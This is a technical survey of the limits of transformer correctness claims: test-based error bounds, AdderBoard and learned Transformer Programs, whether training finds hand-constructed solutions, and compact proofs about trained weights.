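Many domains limit the length of the input. For example, a program with 929 instructions does not fit in the default version of Turkcan's Loom. A smaller version with 512 columns can hold a 284-instruction Sudoku solver. If a transformer writes its intermediate steps as tokens, the limit applies to the input and output together, so it also limits running time. With room for 10,000 tokens, a 1,000-token input leaves 9,000 for the computation.

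The limit often comes from the position codes. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. If the weights contain a table of codes for the first $N$ positions, there is no code for position $N + 1$. If the code for position $i$ is the number $i$ itself, every position has a code, but the numbers eventually exceed the available precision. In bfloat16, for example, positions 256 and 257 get the same code. This second failure is harder to notice than a missing table entry because the formula still produces a code.

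Yang and colleagues describe other codes that stay bounded, such as $i/n$ for position $i$ in an input of length $n$. These codes get closer together as the input grows. In bfloat16, with 1,000 positions, the last 500 share at most 129 different codes. In a text generator, $n$ also grows with each new token, which changes the codes of all the earlier positions.

Some theorems cover every input length by using a separate transformer for each one. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) calls this set a *transformer family*. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) requires one fixed program to produce the weights for every length and another to produce the position codes, both using very little memory. A network built for length 1,000 has a guarantee only for inputs of that length. To handle another length, the user has to run both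 programs again or, if the input is shorter, pad it in a way the proof allows.

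## What testing shows and what it cannot

Many networks have no correctness theorem, and when a network has one, its users may doubt the theorem's premises. In either case, users can run the network on a sample of inputs and count the wrong answers. The sample size limits how low an error rate they can establish.

### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a network has an error rate of $e$ on the distribution $P$, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from $P$. The network gets all of them right with probability $(1-e)^n$. This probability is 5% when

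$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the network passes all $n$ tests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its error rate on $P$ is below $3/n$, because a network with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. For 10,000 passes, the bound is 0.0003. At 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$. If the network fails one of the $n$ tests, the 95% bound rises to $4.7/n$. In each case, lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

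The tester also has to choose the network before seeing the results. A network with an error rate of 0.0005 passes 10,000 tests about once in 150 attempts. Someone who trains 150 such networks and keeps the one with the best score has a 64% chance of getting a perfect score, even though every network's error rate is above 0.0003. A second test on fresh inputs would almost certainly find errors in the chosen network.

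### Ten thousand sums out of $10^{20}$

AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest network that adds two ten-digit numbers, grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train one. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Under the contest's rules, a weight used in several places counts as one parameter, and fixed sinusoidal position encodings don't count.

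An entry must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time. The code around it must be generic enough to work for another task with different weights. The official checker tests every entry on the same 10,000 random pairs and on ten edge cases, such as the longest chains of carries. An entry needs 99% accuracy to qualify.

In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both had perfect scores. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that also gets all 10,010 sums right. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes. The adder passed the checker with three different random seeds.

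Records this small depend on what counts as a parameter. *TinyAdder* concedes that its hand-made network with nine parameters pushes the rules. In Ganesan's next session, the agents got the count down to one by turning four weights into constants in the code, and a stricter count brought it back to five. Ganesan gives the previous record as 6, which is disputed, or 10 under strict counting.

Papailiopoulos calls a hand-coded entry a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition. An argument about the weights could supply such a proof, but the contest only requires entries, whether hand-coded or trained, to pass the test. With $10^{20}$ possible sums, an error rate just under 0.0003 would still mean almost $3 \times 10^{16}$ wrong answers. The 99% threshold allows a much higher error rate. One trained entry has an accuracy of 99.03%, or about 97 wrong answers in the test.

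The random pairs also contain very few of the hardest sums. In the last column, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 10 or more and start a carry. In every other column, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to exactly 9, which produces a carry only if one comes in. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry starts in the last column and passes through all nine others. The probability of such a sum is

$$0.45 \times 0.1^9 = 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

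A carry can also start in a later column and pass through fewer others:

| Columns that the carry passes through | Probability for a random sum | Expected number in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 0.00315 | 32 |
| At least 4 | 0.00027 | 2.7 |
| At least 5 | 0.0000225 | 0.2 |
| At least 7 | 0.000000135 | 0.001 |
| All 9 | 0.00000000045 | 0.0000045 |

Sums in which all ten columns produce a carry are much more common, about 1 in 500, because most of those columns start a carry of their own.

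A set of 10,000 random sums has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of including one in which a carry passes through all nine columns. There are 45 billion sums of this kind, and a network that got all of them wrong but every other sum right would almost certainly have a perfect score on the 10,000. A tester would have to draw about 6.7 billion random sums for a 95% chance of including one of this kind.

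Zarechnev ran into the same problem in training and added many sums with long carries to the examples. A tester can also include more long carries by drawing, say, 3,000 random sums for each length of carry chain. If the network gets them all right, the tester can be 95% confident, for each length separately, that the error rate is below 0.001. AdderBoard's ten edge cases would probably expose a network that always fails on the longest chains, but they don't lower the bound on the error rate because they are not a random sample.

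### Learned programs with perfect scores

Testers can only target the difficult inputs they know about. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, found failures that nobody had targeted. A Transformer Program is a transformer whose architecture allows only simple discrete operations, so that software can convert the trained weights into readable Python code. Lee and colleagues trained 240 of these networks for each of nine tasks and selected the best.

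They also changed the way of scoring. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, which describes a contest much like AdderBoard, gives credit only if the complete sum is right. Earlier work on Transformer Programs reported token accuracy, the share of individual output tokens that are right. Sequence accuracy, the share of complete answers that are right, can be far lower:

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
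|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs (histogram) | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a sequence | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Add, with letters marking the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The histogram program replaces each value with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Its inputs contain one to seven values, each one of six symbols. The program scored perfectly on the test sample, but an automated search for counterexamples found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4. It should output 7 at every position but outputs 6.

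The Python program correctly counts seven copies of a symbol, but its list of possible answers ends at 6 because the list came from the training examples, and none of them contained the same symbol seven times. Only about 1 in 47,000 random sequences of seven symbols consists of a single repeated symbol.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second histogram network, trained with a different random seed, on all 335,922 possible inputs. It got 42 wrong: all six inputs with seven equal symbols, and 36 of the 216 inputs in which a symbol occurs exactly six times. The answer 6 was on this network's list, so a missing answer explains only some of its mistakes.

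If a tester drew 10,000 inputs uniformly from the full list, the probability of missing all 42 would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.29$$

This probability assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly from the list, so it doesn't apply to the test by Lee and colleagues, who used a random generator. With uniform sampling, the tester's conclusion that the error rate is below 0.0003 would still be correct, because the network's actual rate is 0.000125.

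To repair the network, the researchers retrained it from scratch with many more examples in which one symbol dominates. They did this with five random seeds, and all five networks got all 335,922 inputs of up to seven symbols right. Although gradient descent found the weights, this exhaustive check proves the networks correct for those inputs, but not for longer ones.

The same approach worked badly for sorting. The original sorting program had a perfect test score but turned six copies of 3 into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Five ordinary sorting networks averaged 11 errors each on the 19,530 possible inputs. After the researchers added examples with repeated values, the networks could sort six equal values, but the average rose to 48. About 30 attempts with different mixtures of examples produced only one network with no errors.

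That network is still correct on its whole domain. If the researchers had selected it for a perfect score on a random sample, that score would have been weaker evidence of correctness. But a check of every input is conclusive no matter how many earlier networks failed.

### When a better choice of tests does not help

Most domains are too large to test exhaustively, and choosing the inputs cleverly may not help. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove that this is so for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits that a given hard-attention transformer architecture can compute, once the architecture is enlarged with one attention head and six extra numbers per vector. For each of the $2^n$ possible inputs, the larger architecture has weights that give the wrong answer on that input alone.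 Each test rules out only one of these faulty networks, so ruling them all out takes $2^n$ tests.

Training might never produce such weights, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also examined trained networks. The networks received two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and had to decide whether the sum was right. The researchers trained 150 networks for each of three number lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits) and ran strict checks, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. One network for 8-bit numbers, 10 for 10-bit numbers and 44 for 12-bit numbers passed these checks but still made errors on a larger test set.

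The ten faulty networks for 10-bit numbers had no errors in common. To catch all ten with 95% probability, a tester would have to draw 3,010,601 examples at random from the test set, about 96% of it. Drawing only correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest bits made detection easier, but one of the faulty 12-bit networks made no errors on such examples.

The theorem limits testers who see only inputs and outputs. Someone who can inspect the weights may need far fewer checks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, covered $10^{16}$ card numbers with 145 states because they knew how the network combines digits.

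### Runs of a million steps

Even a tiny error rate matters if a network has to perform many steps in a row. If each of $N$ steps fails independently with probability $e$, the whole run succeeds with probability

$$(1-e)^N \approx \exp(-Ne)$$

For a 99% chance of a million correct steps, the per-step error rate $e$ must be about $10^{-8}$. Showing this with 95% confidence takes $3/10^{-8}$, or $3 \times 10^8$, independent trials without a failure. A test of 10,000 steps without a failure supports a 99% chance of success only for runs of up to about 33 steps.

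A tester could instead try 300 complete runs of a million steps. If none fails, the failure rate per run is below $3/300$, or 1%. This takes the same $3 \times 10^8$ steps in total, but it is a better test because it assumes only that the runs are independent, not the individual steps.

The steps a language model performs are often not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the formula above but finds that models' accuracy changes during a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because a model may recover from an error and because dependence between errors can raise or lower the true success rate. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), real runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

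Errors can also cluster. *LEAD* (2026) reports that they are concentrated on a few hard steps. This is to be expected in a constructed computer that always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose one step of a million-step program triggers a fault every time. The average error rate is then one in a million, and the formula gives a 37% success rate, but every run fails. A random sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing the fault.

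*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the error rate per step from a random subset of steps, to avoid the cost of a full run. The rate hardly changed as the puzzle grew, which is encouraging for larger puzzles. But the average can be stable even if a few steps always fail. If the network and the software are deterministic, 300 runs of the same program on the same data provide no more evidence than one.

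### Ultra-high dependability

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

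They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no information about it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Software has an even chance of surviving the next $10^9$ hours only if it has already run for $10^9$ hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure. Similarly, a 99% chance of a million further correct steps requires 99 million correct steps beforehand. This is the same order of magnitude as the $3 \times 10^8$ trials above, which come from a different statistical method.

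Finding and fixing faults during the test has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so restoring confidence takes another long period without failures. Retraining a network is a drastic fix because it can change every weight, and the sorting networks that got worse are an example of the risk.

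Faster computers have extended what tests can establish. A small network that completes 1,000 trials per second needs three and a half days for $3 \times 10^8$ trials, but would need about three billion years for $10^{20}$. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that when large numbers of simulated tests are possible, errors in the test software and its reference answers become a greater concern.

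Claims that tests cannot support need another source of confidence, such as a proof. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof can contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of a product rather than to the product itself. They thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The certified internet routing table of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is a plausible example today.

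The 2011 article describes a proof as evidence that a system is perfect, not that its failure rate is below some small number. It also criticizes the failure to collect data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

### What a test can reveal about a proof

A test runs the real weights, software and chip, so it can expose a false premise in the proof. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that some premise fails. If that failure would cause errors on one input in a thousand, 10,000 random tests without an error reduce the probability to about five in a million. If it would cause errors on one input in a billion, the same tests leave the probability at almost exactly 10%. Testing is therefore good at detecting a badly wrong premise, such as a number format too coarse for most inputs, but a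 proof has to deal with the rare failures.

The test must use the same version of the network as the application. During training, the networks of Lee and colleagues blend several possible operations, and only later settle on one. At one stage, an addition network got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the Python program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16% right. The number format matters too. AdderBoard's hand-coded entries with 33 and 36 parameters use float64, so their perfect scores don't show that they would work in float32.

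The test can also be faulty. Lee and colleagues inherited a generator of addition problems that limited the second number to one digit, although the task allowed two, and they corrected it before training. No score on the original problems could have shown whether a network can add two two-digit numbers.

Ganesan describes a subtler mistake, in which an AI agent wrote the scoring rule for a search for smaller sorting networks but entered the range of scores backwards, so a new record would have scored worse than the old one. An automatic validation, an audit by another agent and an independent check of the result all missed this. The validation had confirmed that known examples got the right values, but not that better examples got higher scores, and Ganesan now recommends checking both.

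## Whether training finds the constructed solution

A correctness theorem about constructed weights applies to those weights, not to every network with the same architecture. People sometimes overlook this and conclude that because some weights make an architecture compute $f$, a network with that architecture trained on examples of $f$ also computes $f$.

A construction does not support any of the premises needed to conclude that training will find the right function. First, training would have to reach weights that fit the examples. Second, either the examples would have to rule out every other function the architecture can compute, or training would have to favour the right function among those that fit.

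It can be hard to train a transformer even to fit its training examples. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes SpamLang, an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Hand-picked weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size. But when a transformer with 106 million parameters was trained on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The last layer turns a vector of 576 numbers into one logit per symbol, so the errors in all the logits must pass back through those 576 numbers.

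Researchers who prove such constructions usually acknowledge that training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein state that their theorems give no guarantee about learning. They add that transformers are hard to train on automata tasks, although their construction handles such tasks.

### What the examples leave open

Suppose unit $i$ in a network's first layer computes $z_i = \sum_k W_{ik}x_k + b_i$. The gradient for one of its weights is

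$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ik}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_k$$

If the input $x_k$ is 0 in every training example, this gradient is always 0, however many examples there are. Theorem 3 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that, under plain gradient descent and several common variants, including Adam and AdamW, the weight then keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the optimiser uses weight decay.

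This happened to the day-of-week networks that failed outside the two centuries they trained on. They had separate inputs for the leading digits of the year, and the inputs for other centuries were 0 throughout training. The researchers then replaced these inputs with a single number for the century, which varied in training. Accuracy in unseen centuries was 0.6% to 2.9%, well below chance. The encoding was therefore not the only problem, since dates from two centuries also don't determine the weekdays in the others.

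The theorem's other part applies to every learning method. Suppose two tax schedules agree up to an income of $600,000, but one has a rate two percentage points higher on income above that. The taxes on $1 million then differ by $8,000. A deterministic learner that sees only incomes up to $500,000 gets identical examples from both schedules, so it returns the same network. At $1 million, that network must be wrong by at least $4,000 for one of the schedules. Someone who writes the weights from the specification does not have this problem, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that their comparison between written and trained networks is not symmetric.

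### When the gradient carries too little information

The card-number checksum is hard to learn through training, even with plenty of examples. This checksum, the Luhn rule, doubles every other digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and accepts the number if the total is a multiple of 10. Other schemes of the same type double a different set of positions.

When the digits are random, a number has a one in ten chance of being valid even if all but one of its digits are known, so no partial set of digits helps predict whether the number is valid. The labels from two different schemes are also almost uncorrelated. If the schemes treat at least one position alike and $m$ positions differently, the covariance of their labels is $0.05 \times 0.2^m$. For $m = 8$ that is about 0.00000013, compared with 0.09 for a scheme with itself.

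Theorem 4 turns this into a limit on how much a gradient can reveal about the scheme. Take a set $C$ of schemes for $n$-digit numbers, any two of which differ in at least $\delta n$ positions. At any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient across these schemes is at most

$$G^2\left(\frac{0.09}{|C|} + 0.05 \cdot 0.2^{\delta n}\right)$$

where $G$ bounds the typical size of the gradient of the network's output. The bound shrinks exponentially with $n$ for suitable sets of schemes, but it is less impressive for real card numbers. With 16 digits, the paper's method of choosing $C$ gives a variance bound of about $0.0007\,G^2$, or a standard deviation of 2.7% of $G$.

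The experiments are more decisive at this length. Training on 10.24 million fresh numbers per run left accuracy between 49.3% and 51.0% on a balanced test. Neither a network four times as wide nor a curriculum that started with easier cases did better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the theorem is consistent with this failure but does not imply it. The theorem concerns learning which of many schemes produced the labels, whereas the experiments always used Luhn. A learner that started at the hand-constructed weights would solve Luhn at once.

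*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to majority. The inputs are $d$ bits written as −1 and +1, and the label is the majority among a hidden subset whose size is proportional to $d$. Transformers can represent such functions. The main theorem assumes that the learner receives only polynomially many gradients, all slightly inexact. Under these conditions, the expected squared error stays at least $1 - O(d^{-c})$ for a positive constant $c$, which is hardly better than always answering 0. The theorem covers any differentiable model whose gradients do not grow too fast.

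The theorem cannot be right as stated. Suppose half of the bits count. For large $d$, the majority of all the bits agrees with the hidden majority about 75% of the time. A model that outputs +½ or −½ according to the overall majority therefore has a squared error of

$$0.75 \times 0.5^2 + 0.25 \times 1.5^2 = 0.75$$

before it has seen a single example. Training helps further: one exact gradient step from zero, with a suitable step size, brings a simple linear model to $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 0.36. The argument works for parity because the parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated, but majorities of overlapping subsets are correlated. The paper is therefore not good evidence that gradient descent fails on majority.

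Part of a network can also lack a training signal until another part has begun to learn. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyses a case where the attention weights receive no information about the target symbol until the output layer has begun to separate the classes. Updating the attention weights once and then training the output layer provably fails for some target symbol. Training only one of the two layers also fails. The order of updates can therefore determine whether training finds a solution that the architecture can express.

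### Functions that random weights almost never compute

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function. They use *sensitivity*, the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped alone. For PARITY, every string of length $N$ has sensitivity $N$. For FIRST, which returns the first bit, every string has sensitivity 1. For MAJORITY, most strings have sensitivity 0, because a single flip matters only when the counts are nearly equal.

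Their main theorem covers softmax transformers with $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers, fixed position codes, and layer normalisation without the small constant $\epsilon$ that implementations add. If the weights are drawn at random from a bounded region, then with probability 1 the network has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length $N$. PARITY has none. Random weights therefore have probability zero of computing PARITY at all lengths with a fixed margin, even though Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that compute it. With a positive $\epsilon$ the result is stronger: no weights at all can compute a non-constant yes-or-no function with a fixed margin at arbitrarily long lengths.

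Kövér and colleagues call functions such as PARITY provably unlearnable, but the proof is about randomly drawn weights, and gradient descent does not pick its final weights at random. A randomly drawn number $w$ has probability zero of being exactly 3, yet gradient descent on $(w-3)^2$ with a small step size approaches 3 from any starting value. The theorem also classes FIRST as unlearnable, although transformers reliably learned it at moderate input lengths in Kövér and colleagues' own experiments.

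They explain this by the phrase "sufficiently large", which the theorem does not quantify. The phrase can exclude many lengths. For two layers and vectors of 64 numbers, the number of insensitive strings guaranteed by the theorem exceeds the total number of strings until $N$ reaches 65, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter strings. The experimental evidence on PARITY is more direct. Most strings were insensitive for networks with random weights, and networks trained on PARITY never reached the right sensitivities.

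### Compiled and trained networks side by side

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built a compiler for comparing a known solution with what training finds. It adds loops to the approach of RASP and Tracr, and represents each feed-forward step as a list of rules such as "if the bit on the left is finished and this one is not, update the parity". They wrote three programs for parity, using strings of up to 20 bits as training data and strings of 21 to 40 bits as test data. All three compiled networks scored 100%.

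For each program, they then removed every rule and condition that made no difference on the training data. They call the result a *minimal* program. They also trained the feed-forward weights to reproduce each intermediate step of the full program, while the compiler still set the other weights. The minimal programs and the trained networks generalised in the same way:

| Parity program | Method | Generalisation from strings of up to 20 bits |
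|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | Passes the parity along, one numbered position per layer | Fails on longer strings |
| Sum and modulo | Counts the ones in one layer, then looks up the parity of the count | Works on longer strings only if they have no more ones than the training strings |
| Sequential, relative positions | Passes the parity along using "one to the left" | Works at all tested lengths |

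The table shows why a perfect program can be a poor predictor of what a model learns in training. The first program needs a separate code for position 35, and no training string is long enough to test that code.

Networks trained only on inputs and final answers all behaved like the sum-and-modulo program, even though the relative sequential program has fewer rules (seven, against a minimum of 31) and is correct at every length. Shaw and colleagues observe that training favoured the program with the fewest layers.

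The result was similar on SCAN, a harder benchmark in which a model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A compiled program got every example right but needed up to 512 layers for the longest ones. Trained transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers all generalised poorly to the test sets, and adding layers didn't help.

The optimiser can fail to find the constructed solution even when the training objective strongly prefers it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested this on parity with an objective that also rewards weights with a short description. This objective strongly preferred the weights compiled by ALTA, which took about 870 bits to describe and scored 100% on longer strings. Training from random weights with the same objective gave a network that fitted all the training data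 but took about 2.8 million bits to describe and scored 60.4% on longer strings. Training with an ordinary objective gave a score of 56.4%.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, looked for a pattern in which algorithms training can find. They used graph attention networks, which resemble transformers except that each node attends only to its neighbours in a graph. Breadth-first search explores all the neighbours of the visited nodes at once. Depth-first search follows a single path as far as it can before backing up. Networks trained on small graphs learned both almost perfectly at the training sizes, but on larger graphs the average accuracies were very different:

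| Training data | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and the usual intermediate steps | 94.8% | 11.8% |
| Breadth-first steps stretched out, depth-first steps simplified | 92.9% | 11.7% |
| Answers only | 98.7% | 16.5% |

The middle row controls for the greater length and complexity of depth-first search records. Removing these differences hardly changed the gap. Saldyt and Kambhampati hypothesise that gradient descent best learns shallow parallel algorithms, which many processors can finish in few steps. ALTA's parity results fit this hypothesis, but Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that it is preliminary. They present compiled networks only for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, so a limit of the architecture could explain some of the trouble with depth-first search.

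Even on the easier algorithms, training fell short of the construction. A graph attention network with 500 parameters can carry out breadth-first search exactly, but when the researchers trained networks this small from 1,024 random starting points, the best one reached 99.56%.

### Where training succeeds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their written networks with trained networks of the same architectures, none of them transformers. For ten tasks they tried several learning rates, two widths, and training with and without weight decay. They chose the best setting on held-out training data and then ran it with three random seeds. The written networks got everything in this table right:

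| Task | Accuracy of the trained networks |
|---|---|
| Sudoku validity | 100% |
| Hydrogen counts in molecules with 100 atoms | 100% |
| Internet routing, after 3,000 examples | 98.2–98.5% |
| Detecting check in chess, after 20,000 positions | 88.9–89.1% |
| 8-bit addition, after 1% of the possible inputs | 42.2–54.5% |
| Maze distances on 30 × 30 grids, after training on 10 × 10 | 0.005–0.15% |

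The Sudoku experiments show how a function can be declared unlearnable too soon. The researchers first claimed that gradient descent could not find the Sudoku rule. They withdrew the claim after they tuned the learning rate and trained for 30,000 steps on fresh grids, and every run was perfect on every kind of grid they tested. Similarly, an earlier routing network reached 100% with ten to a hundred times more data. The researchers have theorems for only two of the five kinds of failure they observed.

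Training can also reach a general solution that differs from the constructed one. A simple construction for majority gives every bit equal attention, averages the bits as −1 and +1, and checks the sign. Now let each bit attend $r$ times as strongly to bits equal to itself as to the others. If $p$ is the share of ones and $q = 1-p$, the average of the attention outputs over all positions is

$$\frac{(p-q)\,\big(r + pq(r^2-1)\big)}{(pr+q)(p+qr)}$$

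For every $r \ge 1$, this has the same sign as $p - q$, so all of these networks compute majority at every length. The construction has $r = 1$, but small networks of this type settled near $r = 3$ in ten training runs on 11-bit strings with the Adam optimiser. All ten classified 301-bit strings without error. Plain gradient descent did no better than guessing. A proof for equal attention would not have covered the trained networks, but a slightly more general proof can cover both the constructed and trained networks in this idealised form.

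A few theorems do connect constructions to learning. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, consider C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, whose programs compile into softmax transformers with no limit on input length. Suppose a small transformer implements a C-RASP program, and a larger one learns from $N$ random examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the larger network's error rate is below $\varepsilon$ if

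$$N \ge \frac{M \ln Q + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $Q$ is the number of values a weight can take, and $M$ counts the weights that must be fixed for the large network to contain the small one.

One of their examples is a program that checks whether parentheses balance. For a network with seven layers, vectors of 64 numbers and 8-bit weights, $M$ is about 43,500, ignoring a small constant in the formula. Reaching an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence then takes about 24 million training examples. Constructions that need fewer fixed weights have better bounds, so here expressivity does contribute to a result about learning.

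However, the learner in this theorem draws all the weights at random, checks the examples, and starts again until it gets them all right, rather than using gradient descent. For the parentheses example, the proof guarantees only about a one in $10^{104{,}800}$ chance of success per draw. The theorem therefore bounds the amount of data needed but not the computation. Its conclusion also covers only the error rate on the training distribution, so there is still no proof that the learned network is correct.

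Supervision of intermediate steps can make learning easier, as it did for ALTA's relative parity program. According to Shaw and colleagues, transformers struggle to add numbers longer than those in training unless they receive carefully constructed intermediate steps. But two of the three parity programs still failed to generalise with this supervision, and the graph networks of Saldyt and Kambhampati did slightly better without it.

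### Training constructed weights further

Gradient descent can also start from constructed weights, as it did in the 1994 method. If training changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$, a theorem that covers $w$ no longer applies, and the correctness of $w'$ needs a new proof.

When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to about 81% in one set of runs and 82% in another, although the best runs kept 97.66% and 100%. The results depended heavily on the order of the training examples.

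Training can move the weights away from even a perfect solution because the usual classification loss never reaches zero. Softmax never gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, so every example still produces a gradient. Adam, which these researchers used, also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so even a tiny gradient can move a weight by about the full learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign could move by about 1.0 over 10,000 steps.

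Rules for rare cases are especially vulnerable to further training. Shaw and colleagues prove that if the training data never trigger one of a compiled program's rules, some of the weights for that rule have no effect on how well the network fits the data. Only the penalty on large weights changes them, pulling them towards zero. Further training could therefore erase a rule for unusual inputs while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays perfect.

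If a proof shows that the right logit leads by some margin, the weights can change slightly and the output will still be right. Suppose only the last matrix changes, each logit is a weighted sum of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, and the right logit leads by at least 1. If no weight moves by more than $\eta$, no logit moves by more than $100\eta$. The lead then shrinks by at most $200\eta$, so the output stays right as long as $\eta < 0.005$. If each weight moves by up to 0.0001 per training step, that guarantee lasts for about 50 steps. Changes in earlier layers can grow on their way to the output, so the weights there can usually move less before the guarantee fails.

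The new proof may also be much harder than the old one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain that their certificates take little computation because the hand-written weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. The card-number check, for example, relies on many strings producing the same sums. After a few training steps, the weights would be arbitrary float32 numbers, most of those matches would disappear, and there could be far too many different sums to track.

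An exhaustive check works for any weights if the domain is small enough. The check behind the day-of-week network's certificate covers every date from 1600 to 2399 in eight seconds, and it would run just as quickly on a retrained version. But the original certificate also relies on weights for which float32 never rounds. If the retrained weights caused rounding, the new check would cover only the order of additions used in that run, unless someone also bounded the rounding error.

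## Proofs about weights that were learned

Checking every input can prove a trained network correct, as it did for the retrained histogram networks of Lee and colleagues. On larger domains, researchers have to reason about the weights instead. The origin of the weights doesn't matter, but the proof requires a description of what they do that is accurate enough to replace most of the checking. The designer of a constructed network has this description from the start. For learned weights, researchers have to work it out from the finished network, which is the aim of *mechanistic interpretability*.

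### A network that picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues study transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward step and 8,320 weights. They trained 151 of these transformers from different random seeds. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of the $64^4$ possible inputs right.

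All 151 networks work in much the same way. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each unit increase in the number. After softmax, a 50 therefore gets 3.4 times as much attention as a 49 and about 230,000 times as much as a 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so attention to a 50 raises the logit for 50. The last number in the list also affects the logits directly, through the connection that bypasses attention, but this effect and the effect of position are both small.

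That description explains why the networks usually succeed, but it doesn't establish whether they get close cases right. If the input is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s share 47%. Copying a number typically lifts its own logit about 22 above the others, so the logit for 50 leads by only about 1.5. The direct connection adds terms with a typical size of 2.5, which is enough to reverse the order.

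Each proof therefore combines an argument with a computation. The argument shows that a certain program $C$ never overestimates. For any weights $w$ of this architecture,

$$C(w) \le \text{accuracy of the network with weights } w$$

The researchers then run $C$ on the weights of one trained network to get a proved lower bound on that network's accuracy. They can run $C$ on a newly trained network without needing a new argument. Gross and colleagues devised 102 versions of $C$, which differ in how much computation they take and how much accuracy they certify.

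### Brute-force, cubic and subcubic proofs

The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. It returns the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the list multiplies the count of inputs by 64.

The cubic program relies on a property of softmax. Take a wrong answer. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the number in position $i$, let $u_i$ be how much copying that number raises the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's, and let $r$ be the direct connection's contribution to the same difference. The wrong answer's lead is

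$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}(u_i + r)}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

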